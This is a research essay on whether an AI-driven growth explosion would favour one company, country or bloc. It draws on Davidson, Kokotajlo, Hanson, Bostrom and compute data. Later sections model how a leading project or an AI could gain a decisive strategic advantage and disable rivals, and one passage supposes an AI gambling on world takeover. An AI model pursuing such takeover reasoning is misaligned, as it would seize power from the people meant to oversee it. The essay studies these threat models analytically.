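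Much of the disagreement is about timing. Davidson accepted that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might mean about a millionfold advantage in effective compute. He expected the advantage to fade once software progress slowed, perhaps with many years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so that the leader would already own most of the useful capital by the time rivals had similar AI. Both saw more than a 5% chance of an extreme case in which superintelligent AI designs and builds tiny self-copying machines within three months, though Kokotajlo thought it less likely than not.

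Evidence from existing factories favours Davidson's view. But Kokotajlo's view doesn't require the first robots to double every month if something much better soon replaces them, and a forecast based on existing factories can't rule that out.

### Paying for growth while keeping the monopoly

Kokotajlo's company has to sell enough to fund its growth without selling what rivals need to catch up. This is easy with a lead of several years. With a lead of six months, a company that sold models three months behind its best would be only three months ahead of its rivals in the market, and those rivals could train on the answers of the models it sold.

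*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, projects that the leading company will have revenue of $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, and will spend $40 billion and then $100 billion on compute. Even if the company had no other costs, it would have $40 billion left over in 2027, and at that rate it would take 25 years to accumulate $1 trillion. The first trillion would therefore have to come mostly from investors. Revenue has so far grown faster than Dean projected, with Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly reaching the 2026 figure by May.

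Dean also expected the share of the leader's compute that serves customers to fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% by the end of 2027. The amount serving them would still rise about 27-fold, from the equivalent of 75,000 H100s to two million. So a company can give a larger share of its compute to research and still increase its sales, as long as its total compute grows fast enough. Once that growth slows, giving more compute to research leaves less for customers.

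Keeping the monopoly looks even harder in 2026. Google is one of the three companies at the frontier and owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If OpenAI or Anthropic took the lead, it would have to persuade Google and the other cloud companies to rent out most of their chips to it, and Google would be helping a competitor that was trying to put Google's own lab out of business. If Google took the lead, it would need less cooperation but would still have to acquire most of the compute it doesn't own.

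Governments could also interfere with the trade that pays for growth. Davidson expects them to have very strong national security reasons to act, since a company could use so much industry to make weapons. Hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of new factories would also be harder to hide than a software lead. Binder mentions that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily placed export controls on it. Controls like these would cut an American company off from customers in countries that produce about three-quarters of world output. Kokotajlo thought politics might instead favour the leading company. A government worried about China could merge the country's AI projects on terms that quietly put that company in charge.

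### The leading company in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that Dean's forecast supports, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. The other companies begin three to nine months behind it. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals release systems that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. In August, the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind, largely because China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models.

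OpenBrain's lead in compute is smaller than its lead in software. In August 2027 it has 20% of the world's AI compute, while American companies have 70% in total and China has 10%. Dean's illustrative forecast for the end of 2027 puts the leader at 20%, Google's AI developers at 16% and Anthropic at 11%, so the leader has only 1.25 times the runner-up's share. OpenBrain pulls ahead because by August its AI speeds up algorithmic progress 25-fold, while DeepCent's speeds it up tenfold.

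OpenBrain's sales strategy is also similar to the one Kokotajlo recommends. The company keeps a model called Agent-3 for its own research and releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable and ten times cheaper but still much better than competitors' models. It keeps its next model, Agent-4, inside the company.

The scenario gives only limited support to the idea that a company could outgrow the world by itself, because the US government is so heavily involved by the time physical growth takes off that the actor is closer to a country than a company. In August, the government considers using emergency powers to give OpenBrain the other companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. In October, it sets up a joint committee to help run the company. In one of the two endings, the government merges the leading American projects. In the other, the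 United States uses OpenBrain's AI to build robots quickly.

The forecast for compute has held up fairly well so far. Dean forecast that the leading company would have about 9% of the world total around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. But Google DeepMind had nearly as much, so this doesn't suggest that a single company is getting far ahead of the others.

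Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since revised several of their assumptions in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They put the Chinese lag at about four months on the Epoch index, compared with six in the scenario, but suspected that the index understates the lag. China's AI companies had apparently not merged their efforts, although in the scenario they do so by mid-2026. The update also allows for the time a company needs to retrain its models with new algorithms. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, and so makes it less likely that a short lead would be very valuable.

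A critic of the scenario argued that it should not have a single front-runner, because staff, gossip and published results would move between the leading labs and keep them close together. A co-author replied that the race was closer than he had realised, but he still thought one company would probably have a lead of a couple of months within a few years. By Davidson's numbers, a company would have to start with $1 trillion of physical capital and double it every week to outgrow the world in those two months.

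## Countries and blocs as the actor

The three companies with the best public models in late 2026 are all American, and none is far ahead of the others. If they kept accelerating together while the rest of the world fell behind, the United States might outgrow the world even though no single company did. Such a takeoff would be global among companies but still local in the sense that one country pulled ahead of the rest.

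Hanson thought the Industrial Revolution had gone roughly this way, with Western Europe rather than Britain alone as the winner. He based this conclusion, in a blog post titled *Britain Was Too Small*, on an economic model in the *American Economic Review*. In that model, Britain would have industrialised in much the same way without the Americas, because it could have bought cotton, sugar, corn and timber elsewhere. But with substantial barriers to all its trade, British incomes per person would have risen by 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45%.

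This is good evidence that Britain depended on trade, but not that its neighbours shared the gains, because a country can rely on imported cotton and still outgrow the countries that sell it.

A reader of Hanson's blog later replied to his comparison with a blacksmith who forges an industry that no blacksmith took over the world with industry, but the continent of Europe more or less did. He asked why the same technology had such different effects at different scales. One plausible answer is that techniques spread much more easily between neighbouring firms than between continents, so a group's share rises steeply only if the group is large enough for most of the copying to happen within it.

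### More than half of world output

Davidson's main case for a country outgrowing the world, in his essay for Forethought, is the superexponential growth argument. Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself keeps rising. If AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output and pays for still more labour. Larger economies then grow faster in proportion, and the largest pulls away. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.)

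Growth would have to become very fast for a country's head start to matter. A country whose output is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If it stays 14 years ahead once both economies double every two years, its output will be 128 times the other's.

Davidson begins with countries that don't trade, then considers trade. If two countries trade extensively, the growth of each depends on their combined output, so the largest trading bloc should grow fastest. If everyone got the same AI at the same time, the other countries, with about 75% of world output, could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. An actor therefore needs more than 50% of world output to refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else.

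The table applies Davidson's growth formula to a world of two sides that neither trade with nor copy each other.

| Share at the start | Share once the larger side has grown 10-fold | Share once the larger side has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 51% | 58% | 84% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% |
| 73% | 95% | 99.4% |

A bare majority gives a bloc little advantage at first. A bloc with 51% has to grow a hundredfold before it reaches 84%, and in that time the rest of the world can copy its technology or win over one of its members.

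Davidson doubts that the United States could raise its share of world output from 25% to a majority by trading with other countries one at a time. It would be bargaining from a weak position, because its share would shrink towards zero without any deal, and a deal that keeps everyone's share constant looks natural and fair. Trade also hasn't brought it a majority in the past hundred years.

He thinks it could get there through a lead in AI, and uses Britain as a precedent. By his figures, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The American share is already 25% and can't rise eightfold, so he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's instead. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 8/11 of world output, or about 70%. China produces about 20%, so its ratio would rise from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two-thirds.

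But those four centuries begin long before the steam engine. Angus Maddison's widely used historical estimates put Britain at about 3% of world output in 1700. A rise from 3% to 8% multiplies a country's output relative to the rest of the world by only 2.8, which would take the United States to 48%, just short of the threshold.

Davidson's figures also fit badly with Hanson's claim about Britain and its neighbours. If Britain's share of world output rose eightfold without Britain gaining on Western Europe, Western Europe's share must have risen eightfold too. That is impossible if Western Europe started with more than an eighth of world output, as it very probably did. Britain must have gained a good deal on its neighbours over the whole period, though much of that gain may have come before it industrialised.

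A bloc could pass the threshold without any such rise. Davidson points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. He lists the United States at 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These shares add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if any one of them left, even Australia.

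### Doing without trading partners

Davidson's growth formula treats output as a single quantity, but an economy needs many different products to keep growing, and no country makes them all. If the United States stopped trading tomorrow, it would have to rediscover everything ASML knows about printing advanced chips before it could make more.

Davidson thinks a country with a majority of world output could accept this loss. In his example, the United States has more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading. Output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere, so the US share stays the same, and the US can go on to outgrow everyone else. It might not have to stop trading, since other countries might agree to a deal that spares everyone the loss. He considers a gradual separation especially plausible.

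A loss of two-thirds takes about 1.6 doublings to recover. That is 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week, so he expects the loss to seem small compared with lasting dominance.

But the example assumes that both sides suffer equally. If the United States had 60% of world output and only its own output fell to a third, it would be left with 20 units against 40, or a third of the total. In chips, the evidence suggests that its main rival, China, would suffer more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China could still do damage, because it supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy (Ruberry 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*) and has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

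Losing its trading partners could also slow a country's growth, rather than cut its output only once. In the model that Hanson quoted, trade barriers reduced British productivity growth from 0.4% a year to 0.22% for nine decades. A country with a small majority of world output could lose that majority through a similar slowdown, though a country with 60% would depend on outsiders much less than Britain did.

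### Copying, and a country's own firms

Davidson finds the diffusion objection the most convincing. Countries behind the technological frontier can copy what leading countries have to discover, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the last century.

To stop the copying, a government would have to ban many sales by its own companies, even though each sale makes the country richer. When an American firm sells a robot to a German one, both profit, but Germany also gets a robot that its engineers can take apart. The seller doesn't bear the loss in America's future share of the world economy, so it has no reason to refuse. Davidson adds that making everyone poorer to shut out other democracies would offend many Americans' values.

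He also expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if all the leading AI is American, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. Robots made in Germany would build more robots there, and the German government could tax them.

He therefore thinks a country with a majority could outgrow the world only if it were well coordinated and tried hard to keep its technology to itself. This might happen, he says, if a small group seized power in the United States, ran the government and much of the economy with obedient AIs, and blocked any trade it chose. He thinks it is more likely that the United States and its allies would jointly restrict what authoritarian countries can buy.

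### Kokotajlo's small country

Kokotajlo thought Davidson overrated diffusion. If China were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, he argued, foreign engineers would still need months or years to buy a new Chinese product, work out how it was made and build their own. In six months at that speed, China would make fifty years of ordinary progress, so the copy would be obsolete before anyone finished it. Leaks would also dry up, because AIs would replace the people who knew the secrets.

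Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as invention does, because both would use AI and the copier would start with more clues. He was picturing a Germany that owned or rented powerful AI, while Kokotajlo was picturing one whose AI was months behind. Davidson then accepted that a Germany using Chinese AI six months behind the frontier might well copy too slowly. He still thought it could catch up later, and that competition among American companies might let German firms rent the best AI in the meantime.

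Kokotajlo went further, arguing that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world if it entered an intelligence explosion six months early and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Israel would pay for a robot economy through trade, like the company he imagined. He acknowledged that if Israel had 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, the United States would probably catch up quickly. He therefore assumed that the United States needed six more months, and called this setup unlikely.

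Davidson asked why Israel would be the winner, since most of the firms that an Israeli AI company could profitably work with are foreign. The gains would go abroad or stay with the company unless it merged with the government and concentrated on Israeli industry. Kokotajlo had imagined the company and the government cooperating closely, though he thought the company might outgrow the world even without that.

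Israel also starts from a much smaller base, about 0.5% of world output. Its output would have to double 7.6 times to equal everyone else's, or once every 24 days for six months, even if the rest of the world did not grow. The United States would need 1.6 doublings, or one about every four months. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore much stronger for a large country than for a small one, though in both cases it depends on industry growing that fast while the lead lasts.

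### A majority of the majority

Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of world output. By the superexponential argument, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. If this continued, blocs of 14, 8, 5 and 3 would follow, until only two people were left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

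He gives several reasons why people might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split again. He finds two other reasons more compelling. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite a bloc against outsiders without giving any part of it a similar reason to turn on the rest. And if the actor is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

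The allied bloc looks vulnerable here because the United States would start with 25 of the bloc's 50.5 points and would need only Australia for a majority within it. The other allies would have to trust the United States not to leave them behind next, and they would have far less power to stop it once the rest of the world no longer mattered economically.

### Sunlight and other unclaimed resources

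Davidson also considers a country that outgrows the world by taking resources that nobody owns yet. The largest such resource is sunlight. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase output about a billionfold, or thirty doublings, if raw materials didn't run out first.

This doesn't by itself explain how a country would become dominant. If the United States had 60% of world output, other countries might insist that it take no more than 60% of the sunlight, especially if they expected it to dominate them otherwise. Its share would then stay the same.

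A head start can become a large advantage if whoever arrives first can take everything. Suppose two countries build solar collectors in space that copy themselves every month, and one starts six months before the other. The first country will always have 64 times as many collectors, so once all the sunlight is claimed, it will have more than 98% of it. But its rival would have months to notice and try to stop it, and Davidson leaves open whether the competition would go this way.

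He is more confident that new resources could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose the United States reached 90% of world output because its technology was far ahead. It would eventually reach the limits of technology, other countries would catch up, and its share would fall. But if it had taken 90% of the solar system in the meantime, other countries could match its technology and still have no more sunlight than before.

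### American and Chinese shares in 2026

The United States is much further ahead of China in chips than in models. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute that companies have acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, a sevenfold gap equals a little over two years of growth.

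Individual sites differ even more. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) inferred how much power its buildings could use from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. They estimated that Horinger was running the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

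One site is weak evidence about a whole country, and Horinger isn't China's largest. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. Even that site has only about 11% of Colossus 2's computing power.

China's shortage of AI chips is more severe than any shortage of data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts by the end of the year, about 2.3 times as much. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much AI compute as Nvidia.

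Nvidia's AI chips could supply about 100 times as much total computing power as Huawei's in 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. An AI chip needs fast memory beside its processor, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei that year and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's memory supply is improving quickly, since Nvidia has 73 times as much memory in 2026, but Nvidia's chips are improving quickly too.

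The lag in models is harder to measure but much shorter, perhaps four months or more according to the update to *AI 2027*. The website *US vs China* also reports a small gap, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, where the best American and Chinese models are 2.7 percentage points apart, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023.

China is about two years behind in chips and perhaps four months to a year behind in models. Its companies can make up much of the difference by copying, as DeepSeek did with R1, and by renting chips abroad. If AI systems take over AI research, the number of chips each country can run them on will matter more, and the gap in models might widen towards the gap in chips.

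### Export controls

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the closest existing policy to the bloc that Davidson describes, and he mentions them as a possible start to it.

The controls have reduced China's supply of AI chips, but many are still smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

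Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. According to Epoch AI, American rules as of April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, subject to limits on its use and checks against sanctions lists. Estimates of chips inside China don't include this rented computing power.

Without the controls, chip exports to China could shrink the American lead in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s, an older Nvidia chip, to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so three million would more than double the roughly two million H100 equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Measured against that year's stocks, the American advantage would fall from about seven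 to one to about three to one, or from a little over two years of growth to a little over one.

Beijing limits the trade as well. In *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Crawford (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports. Chinese AI companies therefore have to buy more from Huawei. DeepSeek plans a large Huawei order for a data centre of about a gigawatt, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, though the site may not open until late 2027 or early 2028. Such orders give Huawei money and experience, so controls that keep China behind now may eventually reduce its dependence on foreign chips.

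American chip policy was changing in early December. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) describe a new American rule on chips, with further bills on the way, and say that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between a deal with China and robust enforcement, expects something in between, and treats recursive self-improvement as central to the debate. Recursive self-improvement matters to chip policy because, if AI research is about to speed up, a chip sold to a rival today will be running when a few months' lead is worth the most.

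### One national project

Some people want the United States to combine its AI companies' efforts. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, that the government would run such a project whether or not anyone planned it.

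Merging companies immediately changes how local a takeoff is when measured by project. If the five large American developers had combined all the compute they were using at the end of 2025 into a single project, it would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI, but the American share of the world's chips would not have changed.

The country's share could rise later if the merged project advanced faster. If extra resources sped up research as much as extra researchers do in Davidson and Houlden's median case, a project 3.5 times as large as OpenAI would advance about 1.5 times as fast. It would gain up to six months a year on a foreign rival moving at OpenAI's pace. The gain would probably be smaller, because American companies already learn a lot from one another and a single project might try fewer approaches. Merging would also leave spies with only one target.

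A merger would have a larger effect on diffusion. Competing companies have to sell their AI abroad or lose the business to each other, but a single project could refuse, or charge so much that most of the gains stayed in the United States. This would solve much of the coordination problem in Davidson's argument, but not all of it, since the project would still want to work with foreign firms like ASML and TSMC, which have more to offer it than most American firms do. Davidson thinks the government would have to deliberately restrict trade for the rest of the American economy to pull ahead as well.

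The effects depend on who joins.

| Who pools their efforts | Locality by project | Locality by country | Locality by bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in one country | Much higher | Higher, if the project limits sales abroad | Higher, if allies keep access |
| Companies in an allied bloc | Much higher | Lower, if members share the gains | Higher |
| Companies in every country | As high as possible | Low, if countries share the gains | Low, if blocs share the gains |

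If every country joined a single AI project, the takeoff would be as local as possible when measured by project, because nobody outside the project would be developing advanced AI. But the takeoff might hardly change any country's share of world output.

### Countries far behind the frontier

Most countries have no leading AI company and few AI chips, so their place in a takeoff depends on how soon they can use what others invent. The Industrial Revolution is a discouraging precedent, since income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth of it today.

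In a 2026 model of catch-up growth, by a grantmaker who works on growth in developing countries, poorer countries follow the path of frontier economies with a ten-year delay. In the frontier economies, which include China in this case, machines take over nearly all tasks within 15 years, and growth reaches 18% a year. After 25 years, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. An economy growing at 18% a year becomes 5.2 times as large in ten years, which roughly explains the gap.

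Low wages are one reason for the delay. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, an employer in Seattle who replaces a $65,000 worker saves $15,000. An employer in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, who replaces a $2,000 worker loses $48,000. The length of the delay is

D = h × log₂(c)

where h is the time that machine costs take to halve and c is how many times worse the ratio of machine costs to wages is in the poorer country. If the ratio is ten times worse and costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years.

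If costs halved every year instead, the delay would be only 3.3 years, so poorer countries might not fall much further behind in income than they would in a slower takeoff. But adoption also depends on electricity supplies, factories and skilled managers, which might not improve any faster. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has grown.

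The assumption that poorer countries will follow the same path may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never completed earlier transitions, and that the few that caught up did so by using low wages to enter export industries. If robots take over that work, other countries can no longer catch up this way. The model's author agreed that a permanent shortfall is possible, and he expects trade to help mainly countries that export minerals or attract tourists.

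This forecast seems to conflict with Davidson's expectation that most manufacturing after AGI will take place outside the United States. Both can be right if the machines go to countries like Germany, which has high wages and plenty of factories, and not to countries like Mali. The United States might then grow only slightly faster than other industrial countries, while industrial countries as a group outgrow poorer ones.

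## Why a local takeoff and a unipolar outcome are separate questions

Which actors grow fastest during a takeoff does not determine how many of them hold final power after it. If the United States and its allies outgrew the rest of the world, for example, the takeoff would be local to their bloc, but the outcome would be multipolar if they remained separate governments and none could give the others orders.

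Either kind of takeoff could have either kind of outcome.

| | Several powers persist | One decision-maker holds final power |
|---|---|---|
| Local takeoff | States or rivals restrain the leader, or it chooses not to rule | The leader disables its rivals |
| Global takeoff | Powers of similar strength keep one another in check | A small lead proves decisive, the powers unite, or a group seizes a dominant state |

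Hanson expects a global takeoff in which several powers remain. The great powers of the industrial era are a precedent, since they were all growing quickly at the same time. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that any one of them could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America in 1910 if the others hadn't resisted.

### From a lead to a singleton

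Bostrom described the best-known route from a local takeoff to a unipolar outcome in his 2014 book. One project gets far enough ahead to have a decisive strategic advantage, stops its rivals from catching up, and becomes a singleton. He thought that if takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other began. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably stay close together. A takeoff of months or years could go either way.

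To see how long leads usually last, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads. The second country followed roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months later. The median lag is 20 months, which is far longer than a takeoff of weeks but far shorter than one of decades.

Two projects can end up very unequal even if their takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before the runner-up. An AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover", where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before the runner-up reaches the crossover, and could use that time to disable the runner-up's project.

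An actor with such an advantage might not use it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading group guide to this chapter, Katja Grace (2014) notes that Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely to use it than a human group would. One of her readers gave the example of a government that would have even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed if it tried to take over. The government probably wouldn't try, but an AI that cared only about the expected result might.

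The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the contest to three lengths of time. The first AI to complete its takeoff needs a time A to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rival. The second AI completes its takeoff after a lag L and then needs a time D to prepare a defence. The outcome is unipolar if

A < L + D

If the second AI lags the first by 15 days, and a defence takes 3 days to prepare and an attack takes 30, the second AI is ready 12 days before the attack. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the attack comes long before the second AI can respond.

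The length of takeoff cancels out of this formula because it is the same for both AIs. This seems to contradict Bostrom, but the formula assumes that the second AI can't start preparing its defence until its own takeoff is over. In a takeoff lasting twenty years, a rival six months behind would be nearly as capable as the leader and would have had years to prepare. The formula is therefore more useful for fast takeoffs than for slow ones.

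### A leader under a government

A company that outgrew all its competitors would still be subject to a government. Christiano argued in a contribution to Grace's guide that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious consequences. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold increase would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

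Leading AI companies now start from a much larger base. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, so by the same calculation it would need to become only 200 times as productive. This makes Christiano's first obstacle smaller but does not reduce the threat of confiscation.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some idea of how much power a state has over a leading lab today. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

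The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California had ruled against the government, finding that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The company with the highest-scoring public model couldn't get its own government to accept two conditions on how the government used the model. This is good evidence that a narrow lead doesn't free a company from state control, but much weaker evidence about a company far ahead of all its competitors. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI or Google for models that were nearly as good, while a government with only one possible supplier would find it much harder to do without that company.

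Such a government might take the company over instead. In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would leave a firm with a decisive lead in private hands. Nationalisation would turn a company's local takeoff into a country's, and the outcome would then depend on how other countries could respond.

### Deterrence by rival states

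A country can be far ahead economically and still be unable to dominate a much smaller one. North Korea produces far less than 0.1% of world output, but other countries are very reluctant to attack it, partly because it has nuclear weapons. A country that had outgrown everyone else would need to neutralise such weapons before it could rule the world. AI might make that possible, for example by finding hidden missiles or disabling the systems that launch them.

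Rivals might act before one project becomes dominant. A 2025 proposal describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The proposal's supporters think AI superpowers are already in this position because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. If they are right, a takeoff could be largely concentrated in one country without ever giving that country final power.

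Critics object that a bid for AI dominance is much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. A country that retaliates against a missile strike knows that the strike has happened, whereas MAIM requires a country to act before its rival succeeds. Much of the evidence may be invisible from outside, because a software intelligence explosion could run in existing buildings on chips that a company already has.

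Sabotage also only delays the leading project. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and a rival's attack sets it back by six. The rival is now two months ahead, and the former leader has the same reason to attack. To prevent either from dominating, the two sides would have to keep attacking each other or agree on limits that both could check.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to start a war. They call this situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether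 deterrence works may therefore depend less on the threat of sabotage than on how well states can monitor each other.

### A leader that chooses not to rule

In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that the most powerful mind in the world need not kill people or tell them what to do. Kokotajlo similarly pointed out that the people running a project that had built a safe AI and could take over the world might instead decide to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

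The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 may be a precedent for a leader that had a decisive advantage and held back. One of Grace's readers thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities and quickly built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. He guessed that it would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. If he was right, the monopoly was never a decisive advantage, and the episode is little evidence of whether a leader with one would hold back.

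Restraint also has to last as long as the advantage does. A government that decides not to dominate the world can't guarantee that its successors will make the same choice, and neither can a company, since its chief executive or owners can change.

### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

A global takeoff seems less likely to leave one actor in charge, because no one gets far ahead of the others. But Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could get a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. If Christiano was right to expect something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project or a single AI would be able to take over at 30% or more.

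Kokotajlo argues from military history. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about the same advantage over the entire world of 1910 as a chess player has with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's, which is enough to win about 90% of the time. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as large an advantage as thirty years did then.

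Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. To show how one might last, Kokotajlo imagined projects that can either publish each discovery or keep it secret. Every project can use all the published discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret discoveries has the most to work with. Hanson had asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In this model, the leading project doesn't need to, because it can also use what the others publish.

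Hoarding works only if discoveries don't leak. Kokotajlo argued that progress might become 10 to 100 times as fast while leaks and successful spying sped up much less, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy is much leakier than one AI project, and foreigners had decades to copy the technology.

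A project that hoards its discoveries also has to pay its bills without selling them. Kokotajlo thought investors, a parent company or a government could fund it for about five years. At the time, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing roughly $1 billion a year.

In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He wrote that those six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times as fast for six months to equal 30 years.

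He also considered whether the other projects could form a coalition and share their discoveries only with one another. He thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, since AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. If a coalition did succeed, it would be one very large project, which might itself get a decisive advantage.

### The mistake in the argument

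In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained what he called a big mistake in his earlier argument. He had confused leads measured in hoarded ideas with leads measured in time, which shrink when everyone's research speeds up.

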